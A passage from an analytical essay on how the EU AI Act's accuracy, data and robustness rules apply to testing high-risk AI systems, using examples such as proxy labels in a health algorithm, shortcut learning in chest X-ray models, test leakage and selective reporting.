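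The remaining choice is the acceptance level. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compare two roles for the same melanoma system. If it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, it should perform better than dermatologists. If it supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower level may be enough. A provider that sets the level by comparison with doctors must still choose between the average doctor and the best one, and decide whether the system must do better on every metric or only on some. A provider that makes these choices after seeing the results can usually find a comparison that favours its system. Article 9(8) limits this by requiring metrics and thresholds to be defined before testing, and is probably the Act's most useful rule against the practice.

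### When the recorded answers are wrong

All the counts so far assume that someone knows which lesions are melanomas. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the Act's accuracy requirements as well suited to tasks such as image recognition, where developers can check a system against a labelled test set. How well the requirements suit these tasks depends on how accurate the labels are.

Suppose the recorded answers come from dermatologists who examined the lesions without taking biopsies, and that they identified 16 of the 20 melanomas and raised no false alarms. A product that copies the dermatologists exactly scores 100% on every metric in the table but misses four melanomas. A perfect product, which flags all 20 melanomas and nothing else, scores only 80% on precision and 88.9% on F1, because the four melanomas the dermatologists missed count as false alarms. The two products tie on recall,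 and no metric ranks the perfect product higher. Changing the metric cannot fix this because every metric compares the product with the same wrong answers.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites work by Gruber and colleagues showing that even random labelling errors can systematically bias a model trained on them.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the best-known real case, a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The algorithm was typical of its industry and affected millions of people. It used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, because Black patients have less access to care. At any given risk score, Black patients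 were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The paper estimated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Testing against costs would not have exposed this. In an invented example, two groups of patients are equally ill, but patients in the first cost €10,000 a year each and those in the second €6,000. A programme enrols everyone with a predicted cost above €8,000. An algorithm that predicts costs perfectly enrols the whole first group and nobody from the second, yet it scores 100% overall and within each group. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by examining the patients' actual health, and their study has since become a standard example of a failed proxy label.

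### Construct validity

Psychologists have dealt with this difficulty for decades, because nobody can observe intelligence or depression directly. They call the quality they want to measure a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is meant to. "Healthcare need" is a construct, and cost is one attempt to measure it.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives examples closer to the Act's list of high-risk uses. St George's, a medical school, withdrew an admissions algorithm that had learned from past decisions to screen out women and racial minorities. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to flag fraudulent benefit claims but labelled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy, which also covers honest mistakes. In both cases, the algorithm would have scored higher on a test against the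 same label by reproducing the label's fault.

Coston proposes a statistical test for part of the problem. The evaluator names one or more acceptable outcomes, such as a student's later grades or employment, and one outcome the system should not predict, such as race. The evaluator then adjusts the system's scores to fit each outcome, so that a common outcome has no advantage over a rare one, and measures the average prediction error for each. The system passes only if its error is clearly larger for the forbidden outcome than for every acceptable one. In an admissions example, the model passed when the forbidden outcome was gender but not when it was race. Passing is evidence that a system is valid, but failing is inconclusive because the test can miss a valid system.

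This test would probably have flagged the health algorithm, with signs of illness as the acceptable outcomes and high cost as the forbidden one. But it depends on somebody suspecting cost and on the acceptable outcomes being sound. If an evaluator accepts past admissions decisions as an outcome, a model that closely copies those decisions could pass the test for gender even though the decisions were biased against women.

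*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates constructs that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that are expensive to measure, such as health needs that require a detailed assessment. A sensible remedy for the second kind is to measure the construct directly on a small sample. The melanoma company could pay for biopsies of a few hundred lesions, including some that the dermatologists had cleared.

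For the unobservable kind, a provider can at least show how much its claim depends on the proxy. On the assumptions used earlier, the hiring tool that agrees with recruiters 95% of the time classifies 86% of applicants correctly if the recruiters judged 90% correctly, but only 59% if they judged 60% correctly. A provider who declares only the 95% figure leaves out the assumption about the recruiters' accuracy, which largely determines how accurate the tool is.

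### How providers come to choose easy targets

Developers can choose a weak proxy without intending to deceive anyone. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they decide what a model should predict. Mostly they made do with the data they had. Several had firm minimums for predictive performance, such as an AUROC of 0.7, but were flexible about whether the target measured what they wanted it to measure. The researchers suggest this is because performance comes as a single number, while assessing validity takes several kinds of evidence and some judgement.

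One participant set out to predict health complications of diabetes, starting with heart disease. That proved hard to predict, so the participant switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the measurements already in the model. The score improved partly because the new target was easier to predict. The project was only meant to demonstrate a method, and the participant said the weakness would matter more in a clinic. In a commercial product, the same switch would be metric gaming, but Article 9(8) would not cover it because it happens during development, before the provider sets the metrics for the formal test.

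Guerdan and colleagues call the gradual loosening "standard erosion". They argue against making teams fix the target before training, because people often discover what their data can support only by working with it. Instead, they would have teams set minimum standards for every criterion, including validity, at the start. This seems the better rule for a high-risk product too, provided the team records each change of target. Without that record, an outsider sees only the final target and cannot tell which harder ones the team gave up.

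### What the provider must write down

Providers have to justify these choices in their technical documentation, which is for authorities and notified bodies and is separate from the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the documentation must contain. Point 4 requires "a description of the appropriateness of the performance metrics for the specific AI system". Point 2 covers the metrics themselves, the test data, the labelling procedures, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". Point 3 requires the overall expected accuracy and the accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom the system is intended to be used.

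Neither the Act nor any existing standard specifies what makes a justification good. In non-binding guidance, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), tells providers to tie each metric to the intended purpose and to the risks they have identified. It also recommends comparing the system with trivial programs such as the "always no" product, though not only with those. The agency's separate guide to technical documentation gives much less detail on point 4, asking providers only to identify the most relevant metrics and describe why they suit the system.

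An example in AESIA's accuracy guide shows how a provider can give a reasonable justification for a metric that doesn't measure the risk it has identified. The hypothetical provider sells a system that sorts complaints into true and false, and the risk is that the system will treat a true complaint as false. The provider chooses AUROC because the system has to separate two classes, but AUROC does not count the true complaints that the system dismisses at its chosen cut-off. The provider later adds the counts of true and false positives and negatives, which include those dismissals. However, if the people who labelled the old complaints had wrongly dismissed some true ones, the system would score better on every metric by dismissing similar complaints.

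AESIA's documentation guide describes a provider of a system for granting aid. The provider accepts slightly more false positives to avoid excluding eligible families, and records the reason and the consequences. An assessor can test that claim against the system's false positive and false negative rates.

An informed reader of the Annex IV file could catch a good deal:

- classification accuracy offered as the main evidence for a rare condition;
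- a combined score with no recall, precision or cut-off behind it;
- a precision figure from a test set with far more positive cases than customers will meet;
- a mismatch between the intended purpose and what the system optimises for, as with "need" and cost.

The last of these is the most valuable because only it exposes a proxy label. The documentation guide helps a little by calling for providers to explain what the labels in their data mean. In its example, a column headed AGE might hold a patient's current age or the age at which the patient fell ill. If the health algorithm's makers had explained their risk score in the same way, they would have had to mention cost. A system sold to find the neediest patients would fall short of the Act's meaning of accuracy even if it predicted cost perfectly, but an assessor could not tell why from the score alone.

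Group figures offer less protection than they appear to. In the invented health example, both groups had perfect accuracy, and the harm came entirely from what the algorithm predicted. Group figures do show when a detector works on light skin but fails on dark skin, as long as the labels are sound and the provider knows each patient's group. Data about ethnicity and health are sensitive, so the European Union's Digital Omnibus restates, in a new Article 4a, the conditions under which providers may process such data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only where strictly necessary.

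A plausible justification can hide how the choice was made. "We predict kidney function because it is a serious complication of diabetes" is true, but it omits that the team first tried to predict heart disease and failed. "We use the leading metric in the field" is often true as well. One person whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had built an essay grader around quadratic weighted kappa, the most prominent metric in the literature, which measures agreement between graders. A reader of the documentation would have found nothing wrong with that choice, but the resulting model almost never awarded the top mark, and some students rewrote their essays dozens of times trying to get it.

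Annex IV requires test logs and all test reports, dated and signed, which could reveal metrics that a provider tried and dropped. It is less clear whether early experiments count as tests, and a team that wants to keep a failed target out of the file can call the work exploratory. The Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-cap companies supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. How much of the reasoning behind a metric gets recorded on that form will depend on the questions the Commission includes.

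## Testing on held-out data and why a shortcut can pass

Once a provider has chosen a metric, it must declare the level the system achieves on it. Providers usually measure this by keeping some data back from training and scoring the finished system on it. This held-out test is good at detecting a system that has merely memorised its training examples, but much worse at detecting a shortcut such as the ruler in the melanoma photographs, because the test cases normally come from the same source as the training cases.

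### How a provider arrives at the declared level

Developers usually split their data into three parts. They use the training data to fit the model, and the validation data to choose between versions and decide when to stop training. They should use the test data only to score the version they have chosen. The European Commission's *Article 3* page uses the same division. It defines testing data as data for "an independent evaluation" that confirms the expected performance before sale, but does not specify what the evaluation must be independent of.

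A random split can leave the test set with too few cases of some kind, so developers often use stratified sampling, which gives each part of the split the same proportions of, say, men and women or ill and healthy people. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that this becomes difficult with several properties at once. A company that balances sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis separately can still have hardly any older Black women in its test set. They add that developers may also need to balance the types of device used to take the images.

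The provider should report an interval along with the score. A common method is bootstrapping, which involves drawing many new test sets at random from the existing one, allowing repeats, and recording how much the score varies. For a model that is right on 880 of 1,000 scans, the interval runs from about 86% to 90%. This shows how much the score might have differed if the provider had collected a different 1,000 scans from the same source. Bootstrapping cannot show how the model would perform at a hospital that contributed no scans.

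### What Article 10 requires of test data

Article 10 applies the same quality criteria to training, validation and test data. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, the data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, in view of the intended purpose. They must have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system is meant to be used. They must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. If a system involves no training, for example because programmers wrote its rules by hand, these criteria still apply to its test data.

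A company that sells a scan reader across Europe but tests it at one hospital would struggle to defend that test under Article 10, because its customers have different scanners and practices. But the article does not expressly require test data from a source the provider did not use for training. A provider could train and test on scans from the same ten hospitals and argue, perhaps correctly, that those ten resemble its customers.

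Article 10(3) also allows data sets to meet the criteria individually or in combination. The natural reading is that a provider may pool several small sources. A provider could argue more aggressively that the training and test data only need to be representative together, which would allow a narrow test set. An authority would probably reject that argument because it defeats the purpose of an independent test, but no court has considered it.

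The duties in Article 10(2) may be more useful against shortcuts. Providers must have suitable practices for recording where data came from, examining the data for possible biases and identifying gaps. A provider that records the scanner and department that produced each scan can later check whether the score depends on either one. The text on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* page also lets providers use certified outside services that verify data sets and testing practices.

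The draft standard on datasets should provide more detail. Davenport (2025), convenor of the group drafting it, outlined the 25 June 2025 version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. One clause covers the use of datasets in AI, "especially semantic independence of testing data", but the outline does not define the phrase. It may require test scans to come from different patients than the training scans, which would prevent a common kind of leakage, or from different hospitals, which would also expose many shortcuts.

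### A marker that scores 95%

Suppose a company tests two models on 1,000 scans from one hospital, 500 of which show disease. Staff place a small metal marker on patients they scan in the ward, where the sickest patients usually are, so the marker appears on 95% of the diseased scans and 5% of the healthy ones. One model uses only the marker. The other detects the disease itself and is right 88% of the time, with or without a marker.

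| Scans | Number | Marker reader correct | Disease reader correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, with marker | 475 | 475 | 418 |
| Diseased, no marker | 25 | 0 | 22 |
| Healthy, with marker | 25 | 0 | 22 |
| Healthy, no marker | 475 | 475 | 418 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 880 (88%) |

The marker reader scores seven points higher, a gap too large to be luck. A larger test set from the same hospital would only make the company more certain. A better metric would not help either, because the marker reader also has 95% recall, specificity and precision.

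At a new hospital, where the marker is unrelated to the disease and half the scans again come from patients with the disease, the accuracy of the model that relies on the marker falls to 50%, while the model that detects the disease stays at 88%.

Ordinary training can produce this outcome without anyone intending it. Suppose a network can detect both the marker and the disease, and the two signals point to different answers on 158 of the 1,000 scans. The marker is right on 114 of those, or 72%, so a network trained to maximise correct answers will tend to follow the marker when the two conflict. If the network could read the disease with 97% accuracy, the disease signal would be right in most conflicts. More capable models may therefore rely less on a crude marker, although they may also pick up fainter ones.

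The original test set contains the evidence needed to expose the marker reader. The model misses all 25 diseased scans that have no marker, so sorting the results by disease and marker would show a score of 100% in two groups and 0% in the other two. But this would require a record of which scans had the marker, and a reason to sort by it. Without a record, a radiologist might still notice the pattern by comparing the missed scans with some that the model caught.

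Partial reliance on a marker is harder to detect. A model might find 15 of the 25 unmarked diseased scans, when a model that ignored the marker would find about 22. With so few scans, finding 15 is compatible with a true detection rate of roughly 41% to 77%, and finding 22 with roughly 70% to 96%. The ranges overlap, so the company could dismiss the shortfall as bad luck. It would need more unmarked diseased scans to settle the question.

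### What happened with chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found much the same problem in real hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai images, holding out 20% of the patients from those two sites for testing and using all the Indiana images as an outside test.

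| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai, pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana only | 0.815 |
| All three, pooled | 0.934 |

The network did better on the pooled images than at either hospital alone because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. A network can therefore score much higher on the pooled test by identifying which hospital an image came from. After outside review, the researchers added a trivial program that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital. It reached an AUROC of 0.861. They also showed that a network could tell NIH and Mount Sinai images apart with over 99.9% accuracy, partly from the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right.

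The network did about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai alone. This suggests that the pooled score of 0.931 did not measure how well it could recognise pneumonia within a hospital. The difference would matter to a clinic, because with the cut-off set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29% of images without pneumonia in the pooled test and 77% in Indiana.

This comparison has weaknesses. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so the true AUROC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also applied a looser standard for pneumonia than was used elsewhere. And networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained, though they did worse at each other's training hospitals.

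A second experiment by Zech and colleagues is more convincing because they controlled the mix of patients. They built several training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images from them and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the shortcut raised the held-out score to 0.899 but lowered the Indiana score to 0.641. A provider would declare the higher held-out score even though the product had become worse for a new customer.

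The problem can also occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken in the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common in the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered how it did this only by looking through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored one set of images with inverted colours.

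The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Several groups had reported accurate detectors trained on COVID-19 images from one source and healthy images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the answer perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such detectors, using positive images from websites and figures in scientific papers, and negative images from NIH. The detectors did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

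The researchers ruled out some other explanations. The same drop appeared with simpler networks, and when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. Replacing an image's left-right marker with one from another image also shifted the predictions. The researchers then trained detectors on the Valencia images, where they expected fewer shortcuts because all the images came from one region. Those detectors also did well on Valencia images and badly on images from elsewhere.

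DeGrave and colleagues showed that even a test at an outside hospital can miss shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the chest, at new hospitals as well as old ones. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a detector can use it and still pass the outside test. They concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the detectors' performance. A large drop in performance at an outside hospital is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a small drop is weaker evidence that the detector is sound.

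Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that might work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A model that detects tubes could score well but miss untreated patients, the ones an emergency department needs to find.

These are old results, and both teams used DenseNet-121, a network design from 2017. Later studies suggest that the problem has outlasted it:

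- *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested datasets directly, using networks that look for one kind of shortcut each. If such a network can separate positive from negative cases, the shortcut is present. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.
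- Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from one institution. Its AUROC was 0.76 on held-out patients from the set used for training and 0.67 on the other set. The gap may come from a shortcut, but the sets also covered different periods of the pandemic.
- *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) still names shortcut learning as a major reason for the shortage of clinically useful models, and warns that adding data does not necessarily help.

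None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they cannot show how often current products take shortcuts. But the held-out test has the same weakness for any model, because using the marker raises the score whenever the marker predicts disease in the test data as well as in training.

### Equal scores, different models

A training process can also produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use, so a provider can't tell them apart by that score. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this problem "underspecification". In one example, they trained models to detect eye disease, changing only the random numbers used to start the training. The models scored about the same on the ordinary test, but their scores varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

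The COVID-19 research ran into the same difficulty. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the published instructions could produce a range of models because training involved randomness, so DeGrave's team made small adjustments to a representative model and audited hundreds of versions.

Frohnapfel and colleagues study a closely related problem called predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models disagree about individuals. They propose measuring this disagreement with a conflict ratio. A provider trains many models, keeps those whose accuracy is close to the best, and runs them all on one person. The ratio is the share of models in the minority. If 490 of 500 models recommend an applicant, the ratio is 0.02. If the models split evenly, it is 0.5, and the provider could have given that applicant the opposite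 answer by choosing another model that was about as good.

Models with similar accuracy can disagree about many people. The researchers trained 500 small decision trees on COMPAS, a dataset about whether people in the American justice system reoffend. For about 48% of the people, at least one model's prediction conflicted with the rest. An exhaustive search that found more than two million such trees raised the figure to 52%. One disagreeing model in 500 is a low threshold, so the researchers also count how many people exceed a chosen conflict ratio. In two other experiments, they kept any model within ten percentage points of the best, which is a loose definition of "similar accuracy".

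The method takes little enough computation for a provider to use, since a few hundred models were usually enough as long as the researchers varied both the training data and the settings. On their partly random artificial dataset, models trained on identical data agreed far too often, while models trained on random resamples revealed most of the conflict. The conflict ratio can also be calculated without knowing the right answers, so a deployer could use it on a new patient or applicant and pass doubtful cases to a person.

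Comparing models this way will catch a shortcut only if some of the models avoid it. In the marker example, the marker reader and the disease reader disagree on 158 scans. A radiologist reviewing those scans would find that the disease reader was right and the marker reader wrong on 44 of them, all either diseased scans without a marker or healthy scans with one. But if every model learned to read the marker, they would all agree, and the conflict ratio would be zero even on the scans they all got wrong.

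### Leakage, reuse and selective reporting

A held-out test can also give too high a score if the provider runs or reports it badly. These faults are easier to prevent than shortcuts, and each has a well-known safeguard.

Leakage occurs when information from the test cases gets into training. In medical imaging, this often happens because a patient has several images, and some end up in the training set and others in the test set. The NIH collection has 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, an average of between three and four each. Suppose every patient has four images and a developer puts a random 70% of the images into training. A test image then has about a 97% chance that another image of the same patient is in the training set. If the model is right 99% of the time on patients it has seen and 85% on new ones, the developer will report nearly 99% accuracy, but a hospital using the model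 on new patients will get 85%.

The safeguard is to split the data by patient, as both chest X-ray teams did where they could. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that this makes it harder to balance the parts by properties of individual images. Developers can also search for duplicates and check that every input would be available when the system is used. For example, a record of a treatment that began after a diagnosis should not be used to predict that diagnosis. For language models, the main form of leakage is contamination, in which test questions appear in the training text.

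Reusing a test set also makes it less reliable, though more slowly. When many versions of a model are tested, the best score is partly luck, as the experiment with 10,000 models showed. A company that keeps a product update only when it beats the last one on a fixed test set is also gradually fitting its product to those scans.

The Act defines validation data as data used to evaluate and tune a model, so a test set used to choose between versions has arguably become validation data, and the provider no longer has an independent evaluation. The usual safeguard is to set aside a final test set, use it once, and collect new data for the next major version. An outside body could also hold the answers and limit how often the provider may ask for a score. Neither measure detects a model that relies on the markers, because new scans from the same hospital have the same markers.

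Selective reporting can make accurate results misleading. The pneumonia network had AUROCs from 0.733 to 0.934, depending on the test images. If it were a product, its maker could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.934 on 34,257 images from three hospital systems, including one, Indiana, that the network had not trained on. But the Indiana images made up only 11% of that pool, and adding them slightly raised the score.

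The safeguard is to name the test set and the main result in advance, then report every site separately. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also want providers to disclose how they selected and stratified the test data and estimated the uncertainty. The Annex IV file should contain all the test reports, so an assessor could find the weaker results. A hospital that buys the system normally receives only the instructions for use. It will not learn that the same network scored 0.733 on the NIH patients unless those instructions break the score down by site.

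## Robustness tests that can expose a shortcut

A shortcut raises a model's score only while it correlates with the right answer. A tester can break that correlation by changing the data, for instance by using photographs from clinics that use no rulers or erasing the rulers from existing photographs. Engineers usually class such checks as robustness tests. Article 15 requires robustness, but it is less clear that compliance requires a provider to look for shortcuts.

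### What the duty covers

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes natural robustness, which means coping with changes that arise by themselves, from adversarial robustness, which means withstanding inputs designed to mislead the model. Article 15's robustness duties in paragraph 4 fit the natural kind, and its cybersecurity duties in paragraph 5 fit the adversarial kind. A blurred photograph would fall under paragraph 4 if the lens was dirty, and under paragraph 5 if an attacker blurred it to hide a melanoma.

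The word "consistently" in paragraph 1 is harder to interpret. The narrow reading is stability over time, because the phrase "throughout their lifecycle" follows it. Under this reading, a detector with 90% recall at launch should still have about 90% three years later. A broader reading also requires stability across places and groups of people, since a system used at forty hospitals operates in forty settings at once. The ruler detector satisfies the narrow reading as long as its clinics keep using rulers, but it fails the broader reading if it is also used at a clinic that doesn't use them.

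The Act does not list a change of setting among the risks that Article 15 addresses. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and judged that 27 of them directly address risks specific to AI. Those risks did not explicitly include distribution shift or explainability. The list carries little legal authority, because the four people who classified the requirements were AI engineers and researchers from one institution, and they agreed least about this category. Schnitzer and colleagues also stress that Article 9 requires providers to deal with all known and foreseeable risks, whether or not they are listed. After the chest X-ray studies, the maker of a scan reader would find it hard to argue that shortcuts were unforeseeable.

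### Is a shortcut a "fault" or a "flaw"?

The main support for treating a shortcut as one of the "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in Article 15(4) is Recital 75. It describes robustness as resilience to undesirable behaviour that may result from "limitations within the systems" or their environment, and it lists "unexpected situations" alongside errors and faults. A detector that recognises melanomas only when there is a ruler in the photograph has a serious limitation, and a photograph without a ruler is a situation its training did not prepare it for.

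Article 15(4) speaks of faults that "may occur", which suggests events such as a broken sensor or a corrupted file, whereas a shortcut is a lasting property of a model that works as its training shaped it. The remedies in Article 15(4) also fit shortcuts badly, because a backup copy of a model that relies on rulers will rely on them too. A photograph without a ruler is not faulty if that is what customers normally take. A recital is not binding, so it cannot supply a duty that the article lacks.

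Article 15(5) lists "model flaws" last among the weaknesses that providers must guard against where appropriate. A shortcut is a model flaw in ordinary English, but the paragraph begins with third parties who exploit vulnerabilities, so Schnitzer and colleagues record the risk as "exploitation of model flaws". Paragraph 5 plausibly applies if job applicants discover that a hiring tool favours CVs that mention rowing and add rowing to theirs. On that reading, it would not cover a patient who photographs a mole at home, because the patient is not exploiting a flaw.

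If shortcuts fell only under paragraph 5, a provider could satisfy the law on that point by meeting the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, without ever testing for shortcuts.

Shortcuts probably fall most naturally under Article 15(1). A provider gains little by arguing that a shortcut is not a "fault", because a detector that cannot find melanoma in the photographs its customers take does not perform its task either way. Whether a shortcut counts as a fault matters more for deciding which of the two planned standards, on accuracy or on robustness, should require the test.

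### Robust in what respect, and against what

Tamponi and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies "robustness of what" (the performance that should stay stable) and "robustness to what" (the changes it should withstand). Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They compare two image classifiers for detecting disease. Researchers tested one, which looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides, by attacking the images in six ways. The other, which looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, was trained on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested on American ones. Both tests compared AUROC before and after the change. The second kind of test would probably expose a shortcut tied to the Shenzhen hospital, but the first could easily miss it.

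They therefore want layered standards. A general document would set principles and vocabulary, and documents for each field would list the relevant disturbances and suitable tests. A repository that providers could help update would support these documents. The Joint Research Centre, by contrast, would add sector-specific documents only where strictly necessary. General standards are quicker to write and easier to maintain. Providers could also train their systems against a published list of disturbances.

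For detecting gaming, the argument for specific standards is stronger, because a provider that chooses its own disturbances can choose those its product can withstand. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) gives a general list of robustness and safety checks, which includes extreme loads, monitoring for changes in the data, deliberately injected faults, simulated attacks and calibrated confidence scores. The paper does not present the list as exhaustive, but the ruler detector could pass nearly all of it. Even monitoring for changes in the data would help only once photographs without rulers began to arrive.

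### Data from a new site or period

The simplest test for shortcuts is to run the unchanged model, with the same cut-off, on cases from a later period or from a hospital that supplied no training data, and compare recall and specificity with the original results. This can expose a shortcut the tester hasn't identified, as long as the shortcut is missing from the new data or linked to the answer in a different way.

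The tester needs correct labels at the new site, assigned by the same rules. In the tuberculosis comparison, the Shenzhen images showed confirmed disease, while the American images were labeled for features associated with it. A fall in the score could come from that difference or from the model. A new hospital may also have milder cases or older scanners, or it may share the shortcut, as in the COVID-19 studies.

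The number of cases needed is often the main obstacle. Suppose a detector has 90% recall at its home hospital and the tester wants to notice if recall is only 80% elsewhere. The usual convention accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of positive cases needed at each site is then

*n* = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 199

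Here 0.85 is the average of the two recalls, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. Only people who have the disease count towards *n*. If 5% of patients have it, the tester needs data from about 4,000 patients at each site to find 200 who do.

| Fall in recall | Positive cases per site | Patients per site, 5% ill | Patients per site, 0.2% ill |
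|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | about 690 | 14,000 | 340,000 |
| 90% to 80% | about 200 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| 90% to 50% | about 20 | 400 | 10,000 |

A model that relies entirely on a shortcut can be caught cheaply because its recall collapses. Detecting partial reliance costs more, and testing enough ordinary patients may be unaffordable for a condition as rare as melanoma in the general population. A tester can save money by taking 200 confirmed cases from a hospital's archive. These are enough to estimate recall, though archives may contain mostly obvious cases. The tester still needs healthy patients to estimate specificity.

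A provider that would prefer not to find a fall in performance also has a reason to run a small test. With 100 positive cases at each site, a test has only about a one in two chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. With 40 at each, a provider might detect 36 cases at the home site and 32 at the other and truthfully report "no significant difference", even though those figures are compatible with a fall of about 25 points. A standard could prevent this by requiring providers to report a confidence interval for the fall and to rule out any fall larger than a stated size.

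### Results by subgroup

If the tester already suspects that the detector relies on rulers, sorting the original results by whether a ruler is present may be enough to expose the shortcut, as with the metal marker. Suppose the test set contains 200 melanomas, 180 of them photographed with a ruler. The detector finds 171 of the 180 with a ruler (95%) and 12 of the 20 without one (60%). Its overall recall is 91.5%, but a customer whose photographs never include rulers should expect recall closer to 60%.

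Recall estimates from small subgroups are imprecise. If a system finds 12 of 20 positive cases, its true recall could be roughly 39% to 78%. A tester who checks many subgroups will also find differences that are due to chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The provider can then dismiss a real difference as chance, unless the tester predicted it or confirms it on new cases.

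Even a real difference in detection rates between melanomas photographed with and without rulers may have a cause other than a shortcut. Doctors lay rulers beside moles that look dangerous, so the melanomas without rulers may be the subtle ones, which are harder for any detector to find. Sorting the results by whether a ruler is present therefore cannot show whether a model relies on rulers or simply misses subtle cancers.

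### Paired inputs

Testing the same mole twice solves that problem. The clinic photographs each melanoma with and without a ruler, or the tester erases the ruler digitally, keeping everything else the same. A reliable detector should give the same answer both times.

Suppose the detector finds 90 of 100 melanomas with the ruler in place and 80 without it. It finds 11 only with the ruler and one only without it. If the ruler made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Testing about 90 melanomas both ways gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. Comparing two separate groups would take about 400 melanomas for the same chance. The method also works for text. For example, a tester can send a hiring tool two copies of a CV that differ only in the word "rowing".

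Erasing a ruler from a photograph may leave a smooth patch that no real photograph contains, and the model may react to the patch. Testers can check for this by erasing a piece of bare skin of the same size and seeing whether the answers change as often. A paired test can also miss a shortcut if the model has two. If doctors also draw ink marks around suspicious moles, a detector that uses either clue will still answer correctly when the tester removes only the ruler.

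The reverse procedure is just as informative. The tester changes the evidence and leaves everything else alone, and now the answer should change.

### Removing the evidence

A more drastic test removes the information the task requires. If the system still scores well, it is getting the answers from something else in the test. A tester could cut the mole out of each photograph and keep the surrounding skin, or question a scan-reading system about scans it was never given.

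Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this with six models that accept both text and images. They used multiple-choice questions from two sets named after medical journals, NEJM (743 questions) and JAMA (1,141 questions). Each question combined a short description of a patient with one or more images. The researchers also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, where guessing at random would score 20%. The sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly with or without images. The others scored as follows, in per cent:

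| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, text only | JAMA, with images | JAMA, text only | Image essential, with images | Image essential, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
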